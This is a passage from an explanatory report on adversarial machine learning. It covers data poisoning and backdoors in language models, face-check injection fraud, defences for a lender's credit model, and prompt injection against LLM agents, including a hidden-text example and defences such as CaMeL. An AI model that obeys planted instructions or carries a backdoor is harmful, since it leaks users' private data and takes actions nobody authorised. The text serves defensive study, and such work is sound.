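Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016, and by Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for Tay's offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in International Business Times, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Lee blamed a coordinated attack in the first 24 hours and said Microsoft had prepared for many other kinds of abuse.

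Microsoft could have collected the conversations each day, trained a new version overnight, and released it only after someone compared its answers with the old version's on a fixed set of provocative questions. The attackers would then have had to wait at least a day to see any effect, and racist answers would probably have shown up in the comparison.

Approving new versions would not have prevented all of the damage, however. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by "parroting" offensive posts and only later generated its own. A chatbot that repeats what users tell it can produce a racist tweet without having learned anything, so reviewing new versions would not prevent such tweets. Microsoft would have had to filter Tay's output or remove its ability to repeat users. The press reports don't show how many of the tweets were repetition.

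The lender could run each new model and the old one on the same few thousand past applications, and have someone examine the decisions that changed most. If applicants from the ring's fictitious employer did much better under the new model, a comparison by employer would reveal it. But the reviewer would have to think of comparing employers, and the test set would have to include some of those applicants, because an attacker designs a backdoor so that the model behaves normally on everything else.

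### Is poisoning realistic for most companies?

Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company. They cite the checks a company can make on its labellers, experiments in which poisoning often failed, and their own search, which found no real case by an attacker with limited access. They also reason that an attacker who must alter a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. But their search left out manual attacks, and a ring that poisons the data by repaying loans by hand does just as much harm as an automated attack.

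More recent experiments cast doubt on the assumption that poisoning takes a lot of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports tests on language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

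The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work reliably in any of them with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments with other behaviours, such as switching from English to German or complying with harmful requests.

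A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish on cue is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that the attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

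Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, so no real site was affected. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced these with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages survived the quality filters:

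0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

They conclude from this that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. Most attempts would fail only because the page had no comment section, so the number of comments posted could be closer to 6,300. However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments.

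Studies that continued through post-training had different results. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favor one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. After clean post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the models run an attacker's command. After clean post-training, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (600 million).

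Those results required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers used a different trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. With that trigger and the full amount of poison, the average was 10.5%. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for a simple behaviour but far too few for a reliable attack of this kind. A 1.4% success rate could still be useful to an attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of users.

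Raff and colleagues' judgement holds up best for a company that trains on its own records, where each poisoned example costs the attacker money. For the lender's ring, 300 small loans, each requiring $200 for an identity and $30 in interest, would cost $69,000. That is a lot of money, but 14 loans of $5,000 would recover it, so a lender shouldn't dismiss the risk. The judgement looks weakest for anyone who trains on the public web. It also has little bearing on companies that start from somebody else's model, because they can inherit a backdoor however carefully they handle their own data. Nearly half the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues started this way.

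### When a few hundred documents are enough

Defences that check every item work just as well when the poison is rare. A hash exposes a single altered picture among 400 million, and a signature does the same for an altered loan record. Restricting the sources also remains effective, because an attacker who can't publish on any approved site can't contribute even one document. However, this restriction makes the training set smaller and less varied.

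Spot checks are almost useless when so few documents are poisoned. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training text came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Filters make the attacker work harder, but only in proportion to what they catch. If a filter removes 99% of the poison, the attacker has to place 25,000 documents instead of 250. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly everything, and that this is difficult when the poison reads like ordinary prose and contains no odd strings to search for. Some developers rewrite their training text with another model. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting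 a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would need to control many sites. This would also exclude much genuine material that appears only once.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. That advantage depends on the defender knowing what to look for. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard tests of ability, so a reviewer who relied on those tests would have approved them and seen no reason to roll back the data. Hu and colleagues think checking what the model is about to do is more practical than relying on clean data, because a backdoored model still has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage.

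## How should decisions be made when the model may have been fooled?

Checking what a model is about to trigger also suits the lender, which can redesign its payment process without knowing which estimates are wrong. Its expected monthly loss to fraud is

N p s (1 − b) v.

Here N is the number of applications, p the share that are attacks, s the chance that an attack fools the model, b the chance that a later step stops the payment, and v the amount lost if nothing stops it. With 100,000 applications a month, 1% of them attacks, a 10% chance of fooling the model and loans of $5,000, a lender with no later step loses $500,000 a month. Hardening the model lowers s. Extra evidence, reviews and delays raise b, and a cap on loan size lowers v.

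### The Shanghai invoice fraud

A tax fraud in Shanghai shows what can happen when too much depends on one model's answer. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors said that two people surnamed Wu and Zhou had been operating since 2018. The scheme worked like this:

1. The fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market.
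2. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths.
3. During the face check, a specially prepared phone sent the finished video to the tax platform instead of starting its camera.
4. Once they had passed the check, their shell company issued fake tax invoices to clients.

This was a cheap injection attack. Caixin Global's *Investigation Reveals Your Face Worth Just 7 Cents to Scammers in China* (2020) gives a price of 35 yuan ($5) for software that animates photographs to fool face scans. Such attacks are still possible. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes a test in which staff of the biometrics company iProov got past a remote identity check with widely available face-swap tools and a virtual camera.

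Some people may also have made a business of beating the check for others. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on what appears to be the same case, describes a group that helped other people get past face checks in apps for government services, payments and shopping. A fraudster who can hire such a group doesn't need technical skill.

Prosecutors put the value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, according to the South China Morning Post. Shine's *High-value tax fraud case sees 5 arrested* explains that companies usually buy such invoices to reduce their tax bills, so the seller presumably keeps only a fee. It is therefore misleading to describe the sum as money the fraudsters obtained, as Raff and colleagues do ($77 million), or as losses, as MITRE (2023) does (more than $77 million).

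The state's loss was probably also smaller than the face value. 袁 describes the invoices as ordinary VAT invoices, which buyers can generally use to claim business expenses but not a VAT credit. If the buyers had used every invoice to claim a false expense, the loss at China's standard 25% company tax rate would have been about 125 million yuan, or $19 million. Neither news report gives the actual loss or the fraudsters' income.

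Raff and colleagues suggest replacing the face check with fingerprints or, better, requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key to sign with. A fingerprint read by a phone that the fraudster controls could have the same weakness as the face video. Registration in person would have been much harder to defeat, because the fraudsters would have needed to send someone who resembled each stolen photograph.

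Even perfect identity checks would not stop every invoice fraud. In another Shanghai case, described in Shine's *Suspects nailed in 17 billion yuan VAT fraud case*, the suspects allegedly controlled about 260 companies. They had registered some with false identities, but others were idle or failing firms bought online. Tax authorities found them by noticing how many high-value invoices came from the same companies.

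A limit on how much each company could invoice would have worked against both kinds. Those 260 companies invoiced an average of about 4.7 million yuan each a month over about 14 months. If the tax office had capped companies with no recent record of genuine trade at 100,000 yuan a month, the total could not have exceeded 364 million yuan, about 2% of the 17 billion they invoiced. The cap would also restrict an honest new company with one large order, so the tax office would need to raise it quickly for any company that could show a contract and proof of delivery.

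An attacker who fools a face check gains less when passing it gives access to less. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face swaps to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He took 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per account, and was sentenced to four and a half years. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha whose generated face videos helped thieves take more than 50,000 yuan. Software wrote both summaries, so their details call for some caution. It also isn't clear from either whether transfer limits or small balances kept the thefts low.

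### Independent evidence and rules that can only say no

The lender can ask for a second piece of evidence before it pays. Suppose 95% of honest applicants can confirm their income through a payroll provider, but only 10% of fraudsters can. If there is one fraudulent application for every 99 honest ones before the check, there will be one for about every 940 honest ones among those that pass.

The improvement depends on how hard the evidence is for a fraudster to get, not on how official it looks. If criminals sell stolen identities together with access to the victims' payroll accounts, perhaps 80% of the fraudulent applications would pass. That would leave one fraudulent application for every 118 honest ones, which is barely better than before. Likewise, an underwriter who phones an employer should look up the number independently, because the one on the form may belong to the fraudster's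 accomplice.

The check would also turn away 5% of honest applicants, or 4,950 people a month. Many of them would be self-employed and have no payroll provider. The lender could accept their tax returns instead, but it would have to get them directly from the tax office, because a fraudster can forge a copy.

A hand-written rule can use evidence to override the model. Raff and colleagues recommend such rules where the designer has thought about how someone might get around them. They argue that people can reason about a rule more easily than about a model, and that a rule that is easy to subvert is probably a bad one. For example, the lender might refuse to pay two loans in different names into the same account within 90 days. The fraud ring would then need a separate account for each stolen identity, however good its forgeries were.

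It is important that the rule can only block a payment:

pay = (model approves) AND (rule permits).

An attacker now has to satisfy both. A whitelist that overrides a refusal works the other way:

pay = (model approves) OR (whitelist matches).

If the lender automatically approves good customers whom the model refuses, it gives the attacker a second way in, as Cylance's whitelist did. Sending those customers to an underwriter would be safer.

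A veto rule will still block some honest borrowers. Couples who share a bank account would break the lender's rule, and so might a parent who receives a loan on behalf of an adult child. The lender could let an underwriter lift the veto after speaking to both borrowers.

### Moving the threshold during an attack

The lender normally approves a loan when it expects to make a profit. If a repaid loan earns g and an unpaid one loses L, it should approve when the probability of repayment, P, satisfies

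P g > (1 − P) L, or P > L / (L + g).

With L = $5,000 and g = $500, the threshold is 90.9%. Suppose the lender learns that 5% of applications at every score are forgeries that nobody will repay. The true probability of repayment is then 0.95P, so the threshold should rise to 95.7%. Raising the threshold is quick and requires no change to the model, but the lender then refuses every honest applicant who scores between the two thresholds.

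It also works badly if the forgeries score well. Suppose the lender investigates 200 recent applications with scores between 96% and 97% and finds that 60 are forged. The real chance of repayment in that range is about 68%, so the lender should hold those applications back. It can keep lending to applicants who score 95% if none of their applications are forged, even though the model rates them lower.

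Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, developed this idea at the security company Symantec. They don't try to separate deliberate errors from accidental ones. They divide inputs into "clear" ones, which the model gets right, and "turbid" ones, which it gets wrong. An attack campaign makes turbid inputs much more common, and often concentrates them in certain ranges of the model's score. The defender responds as follows:

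1. Record the scores of harmless and malicious files separately, once their true labels are known.
2. Watch for an abnormal rise in errors.
3. When it happens, recalculate how likely a file with score s is to be malicious, using the scores seen during the campaign.
4. Base decisions on this new probability until the campaign ends, then go back to the original rule.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

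P(malicious | s) = p(s | malicious) P(malicious) / [p(s | malicious) P(malicious) + p(s | harmless) P(harmless)].

In an ordinary detector, a higher score means a file is more likely to be malicious. This may not hold during a campaign, so the best response can be to reverse the model's decisions within a band of scores and leave the rest unchanged.

Reversing the model's decisions in the uncertain band can help or hurt, depending on when it is done. In their theoretical example, it would reduce accuracy from 93% to 79% under normal conditions. During a campaign in which half of all inputs are turbid, the unchanged model is right only 50% of the time, and their formulas imply that the same reversal would raise accuracy to about 84%.

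They also tested the method on handwritten digits and on a malware detector for a USB scanning device. For the malware test, they added 1,036 crafted files to 4,000 ordinary ones, and the new mapping recovered much of the lost performance. They apparently built the mapping from the same campaign they tested it on, so it would probably work less well against a new campaign.

A bigger problem for the lender is that the method needs true labels. Echauz and colleagues expect these to take anywhere from under a second to several days, but a borrower may take months to default. The lender could get labels sooner by checking the identities of a sample of applicants. Reversing refusals would also be dangerous, because fraudsters who noticed could deliberately submit poor applications. The lender should use the method only to hold payments back, and expect the ring to move to another range of scores.

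### What human reviewers can handle

The lender can send uncertain or flagged applications to people instead of refusing them. Suppose its five underwriters each spend six hours a day on reviews, 21 days a month. At ten minutes per case, each can review 756 applications a month, and the team can review 3,780. The table uses invented figures to show how the workload changes with the threshold on a risk score from 0 to 100.

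| Review if the score is above | Honest applications | Fraudulent applications | Total | Underwriters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 990 | 500 | 1,490 | 2 |
| 70 | 2,970 | 700 | 3,670 | 5 |
| 50 | 9,900 | 900 | 10,800 | 15 |

At a threshold of 70, the team has almost no spare capacity. If the ring sent 500 extra applications in a week, they would take up more than half of the team's 900 weekly reviews. An attacker might flood the team with crude forgeries in the hope that a manager would clear the backlog by approving everything. The lender should decide beforehand that unreviewed applications will wait.

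Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 would add 7,130 reviews, at a cost of about $47,500 at $40 an hour. Reviewers would see 200 more fraudulent applications. If one in ten of these would otherwise have led to a $5,000 loan, $100,000 is at stake, so reviewers would have to catch nearly half of the additional fraudulent applications to cover their pay.

People may not be able to identify generated faces reliably from pictures alone. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on real and computer-generated faces. People with typical abilities correctly identified only 31% of the generated faces, and those with exceptional face-recognition skills identified 41%. Guessing would give 50%. After five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hair or teeth, new participants with typical abilities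 identified 51%, and those with exceptional skills identified 64%. The study used still pictures, so people might do better or worse with live video.

Seeing the model's answer can make reviewers less accurate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, and it may also affect people who approve a software agent's actions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

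The radiologists were misled even though they could see the X-ray. An underwriter who sees "97% likely to repay" beside a forged application may have even less evidence to check the score against. The lender could ask underwriters for a provisional decision before showing them the score, although the radiology study didn't test this. It could also slip known forgeries into the queue to measure how many they catch. With 40 test cases a month, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a useful estimate would take several months.

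Reviewers will probably help most when they collect evidence the model never had. A call to the employer can expose an invented job even if the underwriter sees nothing wrong with the form. But this kind of check may take longer than ten minutes. At 30 minutes per case, the same five people could review only 1,260 applications a month, fewer than they would receive at the highest threshold in the table.

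Review also burdens some groups more than others. Suppose that a tenth of the lender's honest applicants are freelancers, whose irregular income makes them look risky, and that the threshold of 70 flags 12% of them but only 2% of everyone else. Freelancers would then make up 40% of the honest people under review. The overall rate of 3% doesn't show this disparity, so the lender should measure delays and refusals separately for different groups.

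### Caps, delays and payments that can be undone

A cap reduces the damage from undetected fraud. If the lender limits first loans to $1,500, the expected monthly loss falls from $500,000 to $150,000, even if fraudsters succeed just as often. But if a $5,000 loan earns $500 and a $1,500 loan earns $150, the lender also earns $350 less from each honest borrower who wanted the larger loan. The cap therefore costs more than it saves once it affects more than 1,000 such borrowers a month.

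The lender could lift the cap for people who provide independent evidence of their income or have repaid an earlier loan. Fraudsters can repay small loans to qualify for large ones, but they would have to pay interest and keep the stolen identity usable for months. Because a cap per borrower doesn't limit the number of borrowers, the lender could also stop automatic payments for the day if first loans exceed twice their usual total. A successful advertisement could trigger the same stop.

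A waiting period gives someone time to discover the fraud. The lender might write to the named person at the address held by a credit bureau and pay out three days later. If victims take ten days on average to respond and are equally likely to do so on any day, the chance of hearing from them within t days is

b = 1 − e^(−t/10).

A three-day delay would stop 26% of the fraudulent payments, and a seven-day delay would stop about 50%. Without the letter, most victims wouldn't know there was anything to report, so the delay would achieve little.

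With the original $5,000 loans, a three-day wait would save the lender $130,000 a month. But if the lender makes 30,000 first loans a month to honest borrowers and 1% of them go elsewhere because of the wait, it loses $150,000 in earnings. It would do better to delay only the riskiest tenth of payments. If these contain half of the fraud, the lender saves $65,000 and loses about $15,000.

These sums leave out the harm that waiting does to borrowers, which is likely to be worst for those who most need the money quickly. Someone with savings can put off a car repair for three days, but someone who needs the car to get to work may lose wages or take a more expensive loan.

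Some payments can go out immediately and still be partly recoverable. The lender could put the money on a card that it can freeze, or pay a garage directly for the repair. If a fraudster has spent 60% of a $5,000 loan by the time the victim complains, freezing the card saves $2,000. A fraudster would try to spend the money sooner, perhaps on gift cards, so the lender might limit spending in the first few days. Freezing an honest customer's card could leave them unable to pay rent, so a quick appeal is especially important.

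### Measuring attacks by random audit

All these calculations depend on p, which the lender can bound by thoroughly investigating applications chosen at random. The 3/n rule used earlier follows from the chance that n such applications contain no attack, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

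The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 audits without an attack, the lender can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. If the auditors find one attack, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

This assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only a share h, the bound becomes 3/(hn). With h = 0.5, the same 3,000 clean audits support only the claim that the rate is below 0.2%.

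The difference can change what the lender should buy. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, then under the earlier cost model's break-even rates, 3,000 clean audits by perfect auditors rule out buying hardening alone, but the outside defence may still be worth buying. If the auditors miss half the attacks, the same audits leave open whether either option is worth buying.

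Auditors should therefore contact the named person and the employer through independent channels, not just reread the form. If each audit takes an hour at $40, 3,000 audits cost $120,000. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits in any case, because these audits also uncover ordinary mistakes.

An average over a long period can hide a short attack. Suppose the lender spreads 3,000 audits evenly over a year, and the ring sends all 500 of its applications in one month. The 250 audits that month would have about a 29% chance of missing all 500.

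Raff and colleagues also suggest investigating customers whose behaviour doesn't fit what the company knows about them. Their example is a translation service user who seems to live in France but submits text in many language pairs, none of which includes French. Such targeted investigations may find more attacks than random ones, but the lender can't use them in the 3/n calculation because they don't represent applications as a whole.

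### Deciding without the model

Sometimes the sensible response is to stop using the model. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) say in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of researchers, lawyers and officials, that organisations should plan for the choice between taking a vulnerable feature offline and leaving it running with mitigations. They expect many organisations to leave it running, partly because removing one component can have unpredictable effects on the rest of the system.

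The lender would find it hard to switch the model off entirely, because at ten minutes per application it would need 133 underwriters to replace it. It could more easily stop automatic approval for the loans under attack, such as first loans above $3,000, and keep the model for everything else. Five underwriters could review up to 3,780 of the affected applications a month, and the lender could test this arrangement for a day in advance.

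There are often good alternatives to a model for proving identity. Raff and colleagues argue that the tax office made its system needlessly vulnerable by relying on face recognition when more reliable methods existed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) require apps and websites to offer people another way to verify their identity, though for a different reason. China Daily presents the measures, which took effect in June 2025, as a response to compulsory face scans at places such as hotels.

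Offering a choice of methods helps people whom the face check wrongly rejects, but it also lets impostors choose the weaker method. If a face check stops 95% of impostors and a texted code stops 80%, an impostor will ask for the code. Requiring both would prevent impostors from avoiding the face check, but it would again reject people who can't pass it. The lender could accept either method for a small loan and ask for a visit to a branch before a large one.

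## What protects a language-model agent that reads untrusted text?

The lender's credit model only produces an estimate, and other parts of the system decide whether to pay. A language-model agent is a program in which the model also chooses the actions. The model takes a request, calls tools such as a mailbox or a file store, reads what they return and decides what to do next.

Suppose an underwriter gives an agent access to her work email and files, then asks it to summarise the website of an applicant's employer. Someone has hidden an instruction on the site, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to email the site's owner a greeting. The agent writes the summary and also sends the greeting. The greeting is harmless, but the underwriter didn't ask for it, and a different instruction might have led the agent to attach the applicant's bank statements.

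An agent that reads untrusted text is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. An attacker can do this without access to the agent by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. The term also covers users' own attempts to trick a chatbot, but this section is about attacks in which the user is the victim.

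### Why the model can't keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that looks up customers might build a command in SQL, a database language, by pasting in whatever name the visitor types. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a blank in it and supply the name separately. The database parses the command before filling the blank, so the name can't become part of the command.

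David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no separate place for data. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Training it to prefer some instructions, or marking which parts are data, only adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that lacks one. He calls the model "inherently confusable", thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and advises against using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

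Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection and SQL injection as one family of attack in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They argue that databases became safe when developers restructured the system instead of trying to recognise malicious text, and that agents need the same change outside the model. David C also recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, so the practical disagreement is small. The comparison seems to hold only for the agent, because a developer can't stop the model from misreading a page. The developer can still fix the agent's list of actions before it reads the page, much as a parameterised query fixes the command before the user's input arrives.

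Developers have been similarly cautious about whether prompt injection can be fixed inside the model. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### How well trained models resist

Training reduces the problem. The usual test is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software, and 629 test cases in which the agent meets planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, when it had no external defence. Part of that resistance may come from familiarity with the attacks, because developers have probably trained many newer models on the most widely used attack templates, as Li, Wen and colleagues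 (2026) point out in *AgentDyn*.

Resistance learned in training carried over only partly to AgentDyn, a harder benchmark than AgentDojo. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in outside data, 1.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

An attacker can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, as a coding agent. The attacks adapted to the agent's responses and succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently. Newer models may do better, but an agent that is compromised this often shouldn't have unrestricted use of customers' bank statements.

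### Limiting what the agent can do

When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, according to a rule that David C repeats from an online exchange between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a lender's agent that has just read a stranger's email could do only what the lender would let the stranger do. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a security model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads unreliable data loses the authority to change reliable data.

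A less drastic measure is least privilege: giving the agent only the tools that its task requires. An agent summarising a website must fetch pages but doesn't need access to the user's mailbox. A login alone doesn't enforce this limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that valid credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. Progent (2025) checks every tool call and its arguments against explicit rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the work proceeds, but ordinary software enforces them.

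Tools that look harmless can still cause harm in combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. Planted text could lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the company's systems. It also needs limits on outgoing connections, because an agent can leak data just by requesting an image from a server if the web address contains, say, a customer's balance. Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, rather than addresses it has composed. A sandboxed agent could still put private data in an answer or send it to an approved site.

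Meta's Rule of Two helps a developer decide when such limits are necessary. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things within one session: (A) process untrusted input, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. An email assistant that can do all three could read a malicious message, collect private emails and send them to the attacker. To remove A, the assistant would accept mail only from trusted senders. To remove B, it would work without the user's real data. To remove C, it would send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

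The underwriter's agent has all three properties, since it reads applicants' emails, holds their financial records and sends replies. The lender could split the work between two agents, one that browses the web without customer files and another that handles the files but reads nothing from outside. But answering an applicant's email usually requires the applicant's file, so that task would still need supervision.

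### Separating planning from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle, that untrusted text an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Their six design patterns control how outside text can influence the agent's use of its abilities, while the Rule of Two concerns which abilities the agent has.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
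|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything from outside | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
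| Dual LLM | A model without tools does the reading, and the planner handles its answers without seeing them | Falsify those answers |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

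The last pattern protects mainly against text that a user types or pastes into the request. The action selector gives the strongest protection but removes most of what makes an agent useful. For example, it could send an applicant a link to the right form, but it couldn't read her letter to find out which form she needs.

Map-reduce suits work that divides into separate judgements. If the underwriter wants every file that contains an invoice, a separate copy of the model can read each file and answer only yes or no. Instructions in a malicious file can then cause that file to be wrongly included, but they can't make the agent open other files or choose a new recipient.

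### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), combines the code-then-execute pattern with a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts and gives a three-line plan much like the one below. Suppose the underwriter asks the agent to look in an applicant's last email for her accountant's address and send him her income form.

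1. A privileged model sees the underwriter's request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

 `email = read_last_email(applicant)`
 `address = ask_reader("Find the accountant's address", email)`
 `send_file(address, income_form)`

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email with two tags, one for its source and one for who may read it. The source is an outsider, so the email counts as untrusted.
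3. On the second line, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter stores the address with the email's tags. The privileged model never sees it.
4. Before running the third line, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The lender's policy might require the recipient of a customer's file to come from a trusted source. This address came from an email, so the policy denies the call. The lender could have the agent ask the underwriter to confirm the address instead.

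Instructions planted in the email could fool the quarantined model completely, but they could not add a fourth line to the program. At most, they could replace the accountant's address with the attacker's, and the tag would still show where that address came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a formal language and likewise shows that a recipient's address remains marked as untrusted when the quarantined model extracts it from an email.

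The policy also denies the call when the email is genuine, because the tag records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. If the lender already had the accountant's address in a trusted customer record, the program could use that copy without confirmation.

The tags must also stay attached when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how the protection can fail if each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. The first agent may paste an untrusted value into its instructions to the second, which then treats the value as part of a trusted request. The remedy is to send such values separately from the instructions, with their tags.

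### How much work the defences cost

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. No attack succeeded if it was of the type that CaMeL is meant to stop. The agent with CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended one.

The results depend heavily on the model that writes the plans. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49. In 22 cases its plan didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 others its policies blocked the work.

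AgentDojo also suits defences that plan ahead, because only six of its tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to new information. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require this. They cover shopping, software projects and daily life, take about seven steps on average, and include honest instructions from third parties. For example, a shop may ask the buyer to log in before paying, a step missing from any plan written before the agent reached the checkout. Li and colleagues combined these tasks with planted instructions to make 560 test cases. The table gives their results for agents built on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

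| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter, which chooses the tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans ahead but can revise the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
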